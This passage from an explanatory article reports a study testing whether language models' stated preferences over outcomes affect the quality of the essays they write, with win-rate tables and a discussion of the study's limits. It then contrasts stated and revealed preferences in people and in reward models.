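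Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the method could detect any difference in quality. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-reward outcome | Low-reward outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
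| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the essays, although the same judges easily detected the effect of asking for more effort. There was still no reliable difference when the gap between the two fitted rewards was larger, or when the models could reason before writing. Harmful outcomes did make the writing worse, but the fitted rewards didn't predict the effect of the other outcomes.

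The study has some weaknesses. In the main comparison, the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs, so they may have missed a small effect. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the task, which may have led them to ignore the sponsor. Finally, the study measured only writing quality, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which language models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

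These results provide little evidence about whether people act on their preferences. A language model answering a questionnaire has nothing at stake, and its training may have taught it to give sensible answers without affecting how hard it works. People often do make an effort to get what they say they want, but researchers have long worried that people's choices on questionnaires differ from their choices in life. Economists call the first stated preferences and the second revealed preferences, and Cattelan suggests analysing them together when both are available.

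For the Vienna students, that would mean checking whether the fitted scores predict where they spent their semester abroad. A developer with a reward model could similarly record which of two answers users go on to copy, edit or ask about again. If the higher-reward answer is no more useful to them, the model may accurately describe the annotators' choices and still be a poor target for training.
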